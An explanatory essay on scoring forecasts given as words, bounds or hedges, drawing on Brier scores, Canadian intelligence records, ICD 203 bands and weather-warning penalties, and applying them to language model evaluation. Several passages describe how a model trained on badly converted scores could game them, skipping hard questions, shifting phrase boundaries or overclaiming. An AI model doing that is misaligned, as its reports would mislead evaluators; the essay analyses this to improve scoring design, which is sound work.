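# Scoring language model answers that give bounds, directions or hedges instead of probabilities

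## How probability forecasts are scored

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. Once the outcome is known, an evaluator grades the forecast with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Meteorologists developed much of this method in the twentieth century, and researchers now apply it to large language models. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, required a number from each model, and scored the probabilities. When language models can answer freely, they often reply "probably", "at least 70%" or "it is hard to say", and no standard scoring rule accepts these answers.

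Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, is asked "Will the bill pass by June?" and believes the chance is 72%. Here are six answers the forecaster might give.

| Answer | What the evaluator must still supply |
|---|---|
| "72%" | nothing |
| "Likely" | a number for the word |
| "At least 60%" | a position between 60% and 100% |
| "60% to 80%" | a position inside the range |
| "More likely than not" | a distance above 50% |
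| "I can't say" | a number from nowhere, or a decision to drop the question |

Only "72%" can go directly into a scoring rule. Someone must first convert each of the other answers to a probability. An evaluator might, for instance, look up "likely" in an official scale of probability words or take the midpoint of "60% to 80%". Every answer in the table except "I can't say" is true to the forecaster's belief, so honesty alone does not determine which to give, and a forecaster who wants a good score will consider which one scores best.

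### The Brier score

The usual scoring rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an answer gives a bill a 72% chance of passing, it scores (1 − 0.72)² = 0.0784 if the bill passes and 0.72² = 0.5184 if it fails.

The rule comes from a short paper by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were "playing the system": it was often easier to work out which forecast would please the verification scheme than to analyse the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that gave them no reason to. (The original version adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.)

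It works because of a little algebra. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r. The expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which rearranges to

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is the price of misreporting, and it vanishes only when r equals p. For a belief of 72% the numbers come out like this:

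| Report | Score if the bill passes | Score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 60% | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 0.2160 |
| 72% | 0.0784 | 0.5184 | 0.2016 |
| 80% | 0.0400 | 0.6400 | 0.2080 |
| 90% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.2340 |
| 100% | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.2800 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, but its penalty for small departures from one's true belief is tiny. If a forecaster believes 72%, reporting 75% adds 0.0009 to the expected penalty, while reporting 50% adds 0.0484, more than fifty times as much.

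Squaring the error matters because scoring by plain distance between report and outcome can favour false certainty. Under plain distance, where lower scores are better, a forecaster who believes an event has a 72% chance would expect a score of 0.4032 for reporting 72% and 0.28 for reporting 100%, and so would do best to report 100%. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an example in which a ball is drawn at random from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. Giving each colour a probability of one third produces a total distance of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. Giving each colour a probability of zero, which is absurd, produces a total of 1 and so counts as more accurate.

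### Calibration is not enough

A single forecast can be scored, but calibration can only be measured over many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, events they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time, and so on. Calibration is different from skill, though people easily confuse the two. If 40% of bills pass, a forecaster who answers "40%" for every bill is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which bills will pass. The ability to distinguish them is called discrimination.

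The Brier score takes in both. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, refine a decomposition that goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, which always states the base rate (how often events of this kind happen). To get the other two terms, the evaluator replaces each stated probability with how often the events given that probability actually happened, keeping the forecasts in the same order, and scores the record again. Miscalibration is the improvement in score from this correction. Discrimination is the improvement of the corrected score over the constant forecast's score.

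In an application to day-ahead forecasts of solar flares, the constant forecast scored 0.211 (lower is better). Forecasts from the Korean space weather agency had a miscalibration of 0.007, half the Belgian observatory's 0.014. The Belgian forecasts still scored better overall, 0.172 to 0.184, because their discrimination was higher, 0.053 against 0.035. An evaluator who checked only calibration would have ranked the Korean forecasts first and found no fault with a forecaster who always gave the base rate.

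Language models are also compared with the constant forecast. On questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, Li and colleagues found Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 for four Claude models, while forecasting the base rate every time scored about 0.216. The models had no access to search and are no longer the newest, so the figures are weak evidence of what current systems can do, but they give a sense of scale. The models' advantage over the base rate was 0.024 to 0.033, which is less than the 0.0484 expected penalty for answering 50% when one believes 72%, so carelessly converting a model's answers into probabilities could easily erase it.

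### A score for every decision

Probabilities matter because people act on them. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, imagine a city that will cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. Forecasts of 65% and 95% are worth the same to that city, since both are above 60% and lead it to cancel.

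The threshold penalty scores a forecast from the point of view of one such user, using a chosen threshold t. If the forecast is above t and the event does not happen, the forecast is a false alarm and the penalty is t. If the forecast is at or below t and the event happens, the forecast is a miss and the penalty is 1 − t. Otherwise, the penalty is zero.

Those two losses follow from what it means to act at a threshold of t. In an example of Levinstein's, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day leaves her 2 units worse off than leaving it at home, and getting caught in the rain without it leaves her 3 units worse off than having it. Dividing each by their total gives a loss of 0.4 for a false alarm and 0.6 for a miss. If she thinks the chance of rain is p, taking the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.4(1 − p) and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.6p. These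 are equal when p is 0.4, the false alarm's share of the total loss, so she should take the umbrella above that threshold and leave it below.

With a single threshold, the penalty is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 72% loses nothing by telling the fireworks committee 99%. Forecasters have an incentive to be exact only when the evaluator adds up the penalties over all thresholds between 0 and 1. If the report is r and the event doesn't happen, there is a false alarm at every threshold below r, and the sum (strictly, the integral) of t from 0 to r is r²/2. If the event happens, there is a miss at every threshold from r upward, and the sum of 1 − t from r to 1 is (1 − r)²/2. Doubling these penalties gives the Brier score. For an honest forecaster, who reports p, the score is p² if the event doesn't happen and (1 − p)² if it does.

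Schervish (1989) showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of threshold penalties. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) write the penalty in the form used here, derive the Brier score by giving every threshold a weight of two, and trace the idea back to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

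A bet helps explain the doubling. Following Levinstein, suppose a ticket pays $2 if the bill passes and is offered at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. A forecaster who acts on a 72% forecast buys at any price below $1.44. That happens 72% of the time, at an average price of 72 cents, so if the bill fails, the expected loss is 0.72 × 0.72, or about 52 cents. If the bill passes, the forecaster has missed out on the tickets priced above $1.44. Those come up 28% of the time and would have made 28 cents each on average, so the expected missed profit is about 8 cents. In dollars, these two amounts are the Brier scores of a 72% forecast when the bill fails and when it passes.

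The Brier score gives equal weight to every probability threshold at which someone might make a decision, whether that threshold is 5% or 50%. Other proper scoring rules weight some thresholds more than others. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, puts most of its weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. The Korean solar flare record has an infinite average logarithmic score because it contains such a forecast.

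Thresholds also show what is missing from an incomplete answer. A forecaster who answers "at least 60%" has committed to a probability above every threshold below 60%, but has left all the higher thresholds open. "More likely than not" commits the forecaster only at thresholds below 50%, and "I can't say" doesn't commit the forecaster at any threshold. Anyone converting these answers has to decide how to treat the open thresholds.

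### Evasion and overclaiming

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters who report a probability get the best expected score only by reporting the one they believe. If the evaluator instead converts their answer into a number, honesty is no longer guaranteed to score best. A bad conversion can reward evasion, which is saying less than one believes, or overclaiming, which is stating more confidence or precision than one has.

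If the evaluator drops every "I can't say" from the average, a forecaster can improve its average by declining to answer hard questions. A calibrated forecaster with an average of 0.19, roughly the level of the Claude models above, expects to score 0.2016 on the bill. Answering honestly would make its average worse, as would answering any question where its belief lies between about 26% and 74%. Skipping those questions lowers the average, which makes the next-hardest questions worth skipping too. Entering "I can't say" as 50% removes the advantage of skipping in this case, because the expected score is then 0.25. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) makes a similar choice for a forecasting app, where a user with no idea can in effect skip a question by entering 50% and receiving zero points.

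*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2022) points out that a weather service judged only on the share of events it caught should always warn, which is overclaiming, while one judged only on the share of its warnings that proved false should never warn. Using both measures together does not solve the problem. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology set its fire weather forecasters an annual target of catching at least 70% of events with no more than 40% of warnings false. Late in a year with plenty of events caught but too many false alarms, a forecaster trying to meet the target would warn only when an event was nearly certain, and so would fail to warn of real dangers.

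Meteorologists call it "hedging" when a forecaster states a probability that differs from their true belief. Below, "hedge" has its ordinary meaning of a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think", which a forecaster can use honestly.

### Bounds on quantities and bounds on probabilities

"Over 4 million people live in the city" gives a bound on a quantity, which a census can check, whereas "the bill is over 70% likely to pass" gives a bound on a probability. The two need different scoring. If the forecaster adds "and I am 90% sure" to the population claim, the bound becomes a quantile, a value that the quantity falls below with a stated probability, here 10%. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024) describes the standard way to score a quantile. For this one, the penalty is 0.1 for each unit by which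 the truth lies above the bound and 0.9 for each unit by which it lies below. Counting in millions, the penalty is 0.1 if the true population is 5 million and 0.45 if it is 3.5 million. Prediction intervals, which have a limit at each end, can be scored similarly.

A single outcome can't show whether "over 70% likely" was correct. Whether a bill passes or fails, the result is compatible with a chance of 69% or 71%. An evaluator with many such answers could check whether at least 70% of the events happened. But a forecaster who says "over 70%" about events it considers 95% likely would pass that check easily, and would pass an equivalent check even more easily by saying "over 10%".

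## Canadian intelligence forecasts: one number for each word

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalled that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, said about 65%, far higher than the chairman had assumed. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the forecast's Brier score would be 0.04 if the phrase meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%.

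Kent and a colleague, Maxwell Foster, drew up a table to fix the meanings. The first version attached odds to eleven phrases, but the two soon decided that neither the evidence nor the language could support such fine distinctions. The second version started from the numbers and had five levels: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). Kent left "possible" out of the table and reserved it, without adjectives, for events that were neither certain nor impossible and on which nobody could put odds.

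Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the table gave language a false precision, and it never became official. Kent suspected that writers also used vague phrases such as "serious possibility" to sound definite while avoiding responsibility if things turned out otherwise. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a survey of what such phrases meant to analysts and policy officials, found that some are much safer to convert to numbers than others. For "likely", 83% of analysts gave a figure within ten points of the most common answer, which was 70%. For "serious possibility", only 49% were within ten points of the most common answer.

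The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) now sets the vocabulary for all US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, divides the scale from 1% to 99% into seven bands and allows two phrases for each. "Likely" or "probable" covers 55% to 80%. Under the directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. But the directive gives each phrase a range, and the Brier score needs a single number.

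### The Canadian record

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. In internal versions of the reports, they put a number out of ten beside most forecasts: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 or 10. One forecast called it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. A manager reviewed every forecast, and other experts often commented on the drafts, so the numbers reflect the office's judgment more than any one person's. Mandel later wrote in the magazine Policy Options that the numbers also reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean.

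Two outside experts worked out what had happened in each case. They coded separate sets of forecasts, except for 50 that both coded, and they agreed on 90% of those. The main analysis covers 1,514 forecasts that had a number and a clear outcome.

The mean Brier score was 0.074, while stating the base rate every time would have scored 0.240. In terms of the decomposition in the previous section, the score breaks down as

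0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074.

The analysts removed 76% of the uncertainty by distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not. If numbers above 5 count as predictions that an event will happen and all other numbers as predictions that it won't, 94% of the forecasts were right. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the chance that the event that happened had the higher forecast was about 95% for senior analysts and 91% for junior ones.

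The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their numbers implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The bias was stronger on harder questions, where people are usually overconfident, and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute it to a professional norm of caution. The analysts had to defend each forecast to sceptical managers and clients, who minded a confident forecast that proved wrong more than a correct one that was too cautious.

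In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined whether an average of 0.074 might only mean that the analysts chose easy things to predict. They started with 3,622 forecasts and could use 2,013 after translating words such as "likely" into numbers. These forecasts, too, were well calibrated and underconfident. Two findings count against the idea that easy topics explain the results. Authoritative "key judgments" were as accurate as the rest, and forecasts of 5% or less and of 95% or more, which should be the easy ones, discriminated less well than those in between.

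### Timid analysts or badly chosen numbers

Mandel and Barnes also asked how much better the 1,514 forecasts would have looked with different numbers. They applied a formula that pushes each probability f away from 50%:

new probability = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ),

where a is a constant that sets the strength of the push. The best value for this record was 2.2, which turns 75% into 92% and 90% into 99%. Miscalibration fell from 0.016 to 0.0018. The formula changes the label on each group of forecasts without moving any forecast between groups, so discrimination and uncertainty stay the same, and the mean Brier score must fall from 0.074 to about 0.060. A different choice of numbers for the same words would therefore have improved the analysts' score by almost a fifth.

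A finding of "underconfidence" is ambiguous when a forecaster chooses a word and someone else later assigns it a number. Suppose an evaluator counts "likely" as 75%, but events called "likely" happen 90% of the time. The forecaster may be too cautious, or may use "likely" to mean 90%, in which case the evaluator's number is wrong. Excess caution is the more plausible explanation for the Canadian analysts, because they could see the numbers as they wrote. An evaluator who converts a language model's "likely" with someone else's table doesn't have this evidence that the model meant the table's number.

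Choosing the numbers after seeing the outcomes also has risks. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own records. They also tried a version that uses only the office's nine numbers, in which 7.5 becomes 9 and 9 becomes 10. This version is almost as well calibrated as the formula, but it turns every "almost certain" into a certainty, so a single wrong forecast among these would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

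### Forecasts that drop out

The 1,514 forecasts are the ones precise enough to score. The reports contained 2,315 forecasts that did not depend on some further condition. Of these, 372 (16%) had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", which the office considered too imprecise to translate. Another 381 had a number but no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too loose for the coders to tell whether the forecast had come true. Vagueness about the probability or the event removed about a third of the forecasts. In the follow-up, 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts (44%) were uncodable.

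Leaving vague forecasts out of the score rewards evasion, just as dropping "I can't say" does, and a forecaster with a good record has the most to gain. With an average score of 0.074, a new forecast is expected to improve the record only if the analyst believes the event's probability is below about 8% or above about 92%. An analyst who cared only about the average would write "could" for everything in between.

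The Canadian analysts did not do this, since they gave numbers to most of their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes point out that few of those numbers fell between 4 and 6 out of ten, where they would expect many if analysts were playing safe. However, the count leaves out forecasts that said "could" or "might", and an unsure analyst who wanted to play safe might well have chosen those words. The analysts were also writing for senior officials, not to lower a Brier score, so their behavior is poor evidence of how a language model would behave if its training rewarded a low score.

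To check whether excluding the forecasts without numbers had made the analysts look more accurate than they were, Mandel and Barnes counted those forecasts as 50%. The mean score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097, still far better than always forecasting the base rate. They repeated the check in the follow-up, and the forecasts still did much better than various kinds of guessing. The check matters more when a larger share of forecasts is vague. If the 2,013 codable forecasts in the follow-up had averaged 0.074, like the earlier set, counting the other 1,609 as 50% would have raised the average to 0.152.

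Always treating vague words as 50% discourages evasion, because an honest probability never has a worse expected score than the 0.25 that 50% earns. But 50% is less satisfactory as an interpretation of the words. In the CIA survey, it was the most common answer for both "could" and "might", but only 60% of analysts for "could" and 66% for "might" answered within ten points of it. Kent listed both words as synonyms of "possible", which he meant to be used without odds.

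Loosely worded events are harder to score. In a separate check, Mandel and Barnes kept the probability and gave the outcome a value between 0 and 1: 0.25 if the evidence leaned against the event having happened, 0.75 if it leaned the other way, and 0.5 if the coders couldn't tell. The mean score was 0.090, which is reassuring about this record, but the method would be risky as a general rule. If an event is so vague that nobody can say whether it happened, a forecast of 50% would get a perfect score of (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0, while a forecast of 90% would score 0.16. It is safer to require a question with a checkable answer before the forecast is made, as most tests of language models' forecasting do.

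### What the words cost

The office removed the numbers before it sent out its finished reports, so its clients read "very unlikely" without the "[1/10]". The score of 0.074 therefore applies to numerical forecasts that clients never saw. Mandel and Irwin (2021) later reviewed the Canadian research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. They found that accuracy drops substantially if readers interpret the words in their own way, and recommended that agencies print the numbers.

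Even if every reader knew the official scale, some information would be lost, because each band covers a range of probabilities. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured this loss with data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From 2011 to 2015, the project's 1,832 forecasters made 888,328 numerical forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, as if the forecaster had used a phrase and a reader had converted it back to a number. They tried four scales. The coarsest has two bands and represents the phrase "we assess that", which reveals little more than which side of 50% the analyst is on. Another has three bands, for low, moderate and high confidence.

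The table shows how much worse the Brier score became on average across questions, with the median in brackets. The "superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bands of ICD 203 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
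| Three equal bands | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

For most people, using the official words makes scores only slightly worse. The loss is larger when the scale is coarser and when the forecaster is more skilled, because good forecasters are often right to give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. The two-band scale changes the 2% to 25%, which raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as large.

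The same effect inflates the largest figures in the table. The superforecasters' 562% increase is an average of percentage changes, and questions on which the original score was almost zero dominate it. It can't be the increase in their average score, because raising that score of 0.093 by 562% would give 0.616, and the worst possible score is 0.5625 when forecasts can only be 25% or 75%. The median of 141.7% gives a better idea of a typical question.

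Rounding sometimes improved scores. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at the most extreme forecasts, those below about 14% or above about 86%, rounding them to the middle of seven equal bands improved the median score for forecasters as a whole by 0.5% but made the superforecasters' median score 32.2% worse. A coarse scale reduces the penalty for overconfidence but also obscures the skill of forecasters whose confidence is justified. Converting words to midpoints will therefore tend to make strong and weak forecasters, or strong and weak language models, look more alike than they are.

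All of these figures depend on the assumption that forecasters pick their words honestly. The tournament collected numbers, which Friedman and colleagues later sorted into the official bands, so forecasters could not choose the phrase that would score best.

### Why the midpoint moves the boundaries

Using the midpoint is sensible if a reader knows only that a probability lies between 55% and 80%, with no part of the range more likely than another. The average is then 67.5%, and no other number has a better expected Brier score. This argument assumes that forecasters use "likely" exactly when they believe the probability is between 55% and 80%. Once they know that the evaluator will score "likely" as 67.5%, using the word that way no longer always gives them the best expected score.

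In the expected Brier score, (r − p)² + p(1 − p), the report r is the midpoint of the chosen phrase's band and p is the belief. The second term is the same for every phrase, so the best phrase is the one whose midpoint is closest to p. The best phrase therefore changes halfway between neighboring midpoints, which is often not where ICD 203 puts the boundary.

| Phrase | Official band | Midpoint | Beliefs for which it scores best |
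|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 3% | below 7.75% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 12.5% | 7.75–22.5% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 32.5% | 22.5–41.25% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% | 41.25–58.75% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 67.5% | 58.75–77.5% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 87.5% | 77.5–92.25% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 97% | above 92.25% |

If a forecaster believes that a bill has a 57% chance of passing, the directive's word is "likely", but 57% is closer to the midpoint of "roughly even chance" (7 points away) than to the midpoint of "likely" (10.5 points away). Similarly, the directive's phrase for 93% is "very likely", but 93% is closer to the midpoint of "almost certain" (4 points away) than to the midpoint of "very likely" (5.5 points away).

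| Belief | Phrase | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | Likely (official) | 0.2451 + 0.105² = 0.2561 |
| 57% | Roughly even chance | 0.2451 + 0.07² = 0.2500 |
| 93% | Very likely (official) | 0.0651 + 0.055² = 0.0681 |
| 93% | Almost certain | 0.0651 + 0.04² = 0.0667 |

The score rewards evasion in the first case and overclaiming in the second, depending on the widths of the neighbouring bands. If the band below a boundary has width v and the band above it has width w, the switch moves up by (w − v)/4. At 55%, where a 10-point band meets a 25-point band, it moves up by 3.75 points. At 95%, where a 15-point band meets a 4-point band, it moves down by 2.75 points. The switch always moves into the wider band, so the narrower band's phrase scores best for some beliefs that fall outside it. ICD 203 has narrow bands in the middle and at both ends, so forecasters near the middle score best by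 saying "roughly even", and forecasters who are fairly sure score best by sounding surer. In all, the wrong phrase scores best for 18 percentage points of belief, 7.5 of them through evasion and 10.5 through overclaiming.

The gains are small, 0.0061 in the first example and 0.0014 in the second, and a human analyst might never notice them. But rewarding a language model for better Brier scores over many thousands of training questions would push it towards using the shifted boundaries.

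A calibration check would be unlikely to expose the shift. "Roughly even chance" would now cover beliefs from 41.25% to 58.75%. If those beliefs are evenly spread, about half of the events will happen, which matches the 50% midpoint, so the forecaster will look perfectly calibrated while withholding useful information. "Almost certain" would cover beliefs from 92.25% to 99%, which average 95.6% if evenly spread, slightly below the 97% assigned to the phrase. An evaluator would need roughly 900 "almost certain" forecasts to distinguish that gap clearly from chance.

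Replacing the midpoint with the average of the beliefs that forecasters express with a phrase doesn't fix the incentive problem. Friedman and colleagues tried a similar weighted average as a check on their results, and it works just as well for measuring lost information. But forecasters still do best by switching phrases halfway between two numbers, and that point may not be the official boundary. If the evaluator updates the numbers and the forecasters adjust their words in response, both will keep moving until each boundary lies halfway between the numbers on either side. With evenly spread beliefs, that happens only when all the bands have the same width.

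Equal bands would remove the incentive to misreport from the start, at a price in precision. The lowest of seven equal bands runs from 0% to about 14%, so "almost no chance" would count as 7% even when the forecaster meant 1%. Friedman and colleagues found that superforecasters lost 40.4% on average with equal bands, against 6.1% with those of ICD 203. (For forecasters as a whole, the average loss with equal bands varied too much between questions to be clearly different from zero, though the median loss was clear.)

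The Canadian scale avoids the conflict by attaching each phrase to a number, with no official bands. A forecaster can choose the nearest number, which is also the best choice under the Brier score. The scale works less well at its ends. The next number after 9 is 10, so a forecaster who believes 96% gets the best expected score by claiming certainty. Adding a value such as 9.7 would reduce the problem but not remove it, because anyone above 98.5% would still round up to 100%. A scale meant for scoring should therefore stop short of 0 and 10, as ICD 203 does by ending at 1% and 99%. An agency that wants to keep unequal bands can instead score each phrase at the boundaries of its band rather than at a single number.

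## Weather warnings: scoring low, medium and high chance at the boundaries

Suppose a weather service tells the public only whether the chance of lightning is low, medium or high. "Low" means up to 33%, "medium" means more than 33% and up to 67%, and "high" means anything above that. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology show how to score such a forecast without turning the word into a number. The forecast gets a threshold penalty at each boundary where the word turns out to be on the wrong side.

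A forecast of "high" is above both boundaries, so if there is no lightning it counts as two false alarms and the penalty is 0.33 + 0.67 = 1. A forecast of "medium" is above the 33% boundary and below the 67% boundary. It counts as a false alarm at 33% if there is no lightning and a miss at 67% if there is, and the penalty is 0.33 in both cases. The last two columns of the table give the expected penalty for a forecaster who believes the chance is 65% or 72%.

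| Forecast | No lightning | Lightning | Belief of 65% | Belief of 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.67 + 0.33 = 1 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.33 | **0.33** | **0.33** |
| High | 0.33 + 0.67 = 1 | 0 | 0.35 | **0.28** |

At 65% the best forecast is "medium" and at 72% it is "high", as the definitions require. At each boundary, the forecaster faces the same choice as Alice with her umbrella. If the forecaster's belief is p, moving up across a boundary t changes the expected penalty by t(1 − p) − (1 − t)p = t − p, which lowers the penalty only when p is above t. This holds at every boundary, so the best category is always the one that contains the belief, however wide or narrow that category is.

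A service can also multiply the penalties at a boundary by a positive weight if errors there do more harm. The weight multiplies t − p without changing its sign, so the honest category still scores best.

### Rescoring the intelligence phrases

The seven bands of ICD 203 have six boundaries between them, at 5%, 20%, 45%, 55%, 80% and 95%. With equal weights, the penalties are as follows.

| Phrase | Event does not happen | Event happens |
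|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 0 | 3.00 |
| Very unlikely | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| Unlikely | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Roughly even chance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Likely | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Very likely | 2.05 | 0.05 |
| Almost certain | 3.00 | 0 |

With midpoints, an analyst who believed 93% did best to overclaim by saying "almost certain". Here "very likely" has an expected penalty of 0.07 × 2.05 + 0.93 × 0.05 = 0.19, and "almost certain" has one of 0.07 × 3 = 0.21, so the official phrase wins. It also wins at 57%, where midpoints rewarded evasion: "likely" costs 0.68 and "roughly even chance" 0.70. (These penalties add up errors at six boundaries, so they are not comparable with Brier scores.)

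An agency can keep the Brier score and the midpoints and get the same result by adding a fixed penalty. Adding 0.0052 to every score for "almost certain" raises the probability at which it starts to score better than "very likely" from 92.25% to 95%, the directive's boundary. The other boundaries need similar adjustments.

### Which questions have truthful answers

Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, derived general conditions under which payments can give people an incentive to answer a multiple-choice question about an uncertain event truthfully. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia (2020), in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*, apply the result to a university that asks admitted students whether their chance of accepting a place is high, medium or low. For a yes-or-no event like this one, such payments exist if and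 only if each answer stands for a single interval of probability, which can be any width.

Suppose the permitted answers about a bill are "settled", meaning its chance of passing is below 10% or above 90%, and "open", meaning anything in between. Each answer has one penalty if the bill passes and another if it fails, so its expected penalty changes linearly with the forecaster's probability that the bill will pass. If "settled" is the better answer at 5% and at 95%, it must therefore also be the better answer at 50%, whatever the penalties are. Splitting "settled" into "settled for" and "settled against" fixes this. The same problem arises when an evaluator records that a language model sounded sure but not which outcome it favored.

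*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) extends the result beyond probabilities and shows that almost every belief must have only one correct answer. Everyday hedges don't meet this condition, because someone who believes an event has an 85% chance can honestly call it "possible", "likely" or "very likely". The words can be scored once someone assigns each one a separate range of probabilities.

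With three or more outcomes, the condition is stricter. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* uses the example of sun, rain and snow. Asking a forecaster which is most likely works, because a forecaster who earns a point for being right will name the one they think most likely. But for some other ways of dividing up the possible beliefs, even into neat blocks, no scoring method makes honesty always the best strategy.

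### Scores that distort warnings

Many weather services instead count hits, misses and false alarms over a season and combine the totals. The critical success index, for example, divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. It is popular for rare events because it ignores the many days when no event was forecast and none occurred.

Taggart and colleagues point out that the best strategy under this index depends on the forecaster's record. A forecaster whose index so far is C scores best by warning whenever the probability exceeds C/(1 + C). This threshold is 20% for a forecaster with an index of 0.25, and 33% for one with an index of 0.5. If both believe there is a 30% chance of a storm, the weaker forecaster should warn and the stronger one should not.

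Meteorologists have also recommended "equitable" scores, which give the same expected score to random guessing and to any forecast that never changes. These scores are meant to deny credit to a forecaster who says "no tornado" every day and is nearly always right. With only two categories, the widely used Gerrity score equals the share of events that the forecaster caught minus the share of non-events that were false alarms. If 10 days in 1,000 have a tornado, each hit adds 1/10 and each false alarm subtracts only 1/990. Warning therefore raises the expected score whenever the probability is above the base rate of 1%, so a warning means only that a tornado is more likely than usual. Of the warnings given at a probability of 2%, 98% would be false. A language model trained on such a score would learn to predict rare events even when it assigned them a very low probability.

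The base rate for the season is also unknown until the season ends. A forecaster trying to maximise the Gerrity score might start by warning at a 5% chance and later switch to 2% as days without the event add up. The extremal dependence score, which the German Weather Service has used to assess its short-range warnings, has a simpler flaw. Its inventors acknowledged that the best strategy is to forecast the event every time. In each of these cases, a forecaster issuing a warning cannot know what the penalty for a mistake will be.

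The penalties at each boundary are fixed in advance. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) extended the method to warnings that combine likelihood with severity, and tested it on a million simulated days. Simulated forecasters rated how likely the temperature was to pass 35°C, 37°C and 40°C, choosing unlikely (below 10%), possible (10% to 30%), likely (30% to 50%) or very likely (above 50%) for each.

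| Forecaster | Mean penalty |
|---|---|
| Good information, correct boundaries | 0.0658 |
| Same information, boundaries lowered to 5%, 20% and 40% | 0.0689 |
| Same information, boundaries raised to 20%, 40% and 60% | 0.0693 |
| Less information, correct boundaries | 0.1882 |
| Long-run climate averages only, correct boundaries | 0.4178 |

Exaggerating and playing safe each raised the penalty by about 5%, while having less information nearly tripled it. Any given forecaster scores best by being honest, but a well-informed forecaster who exaggerates will beat an honest one who knows much less. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model is using the words as defined.

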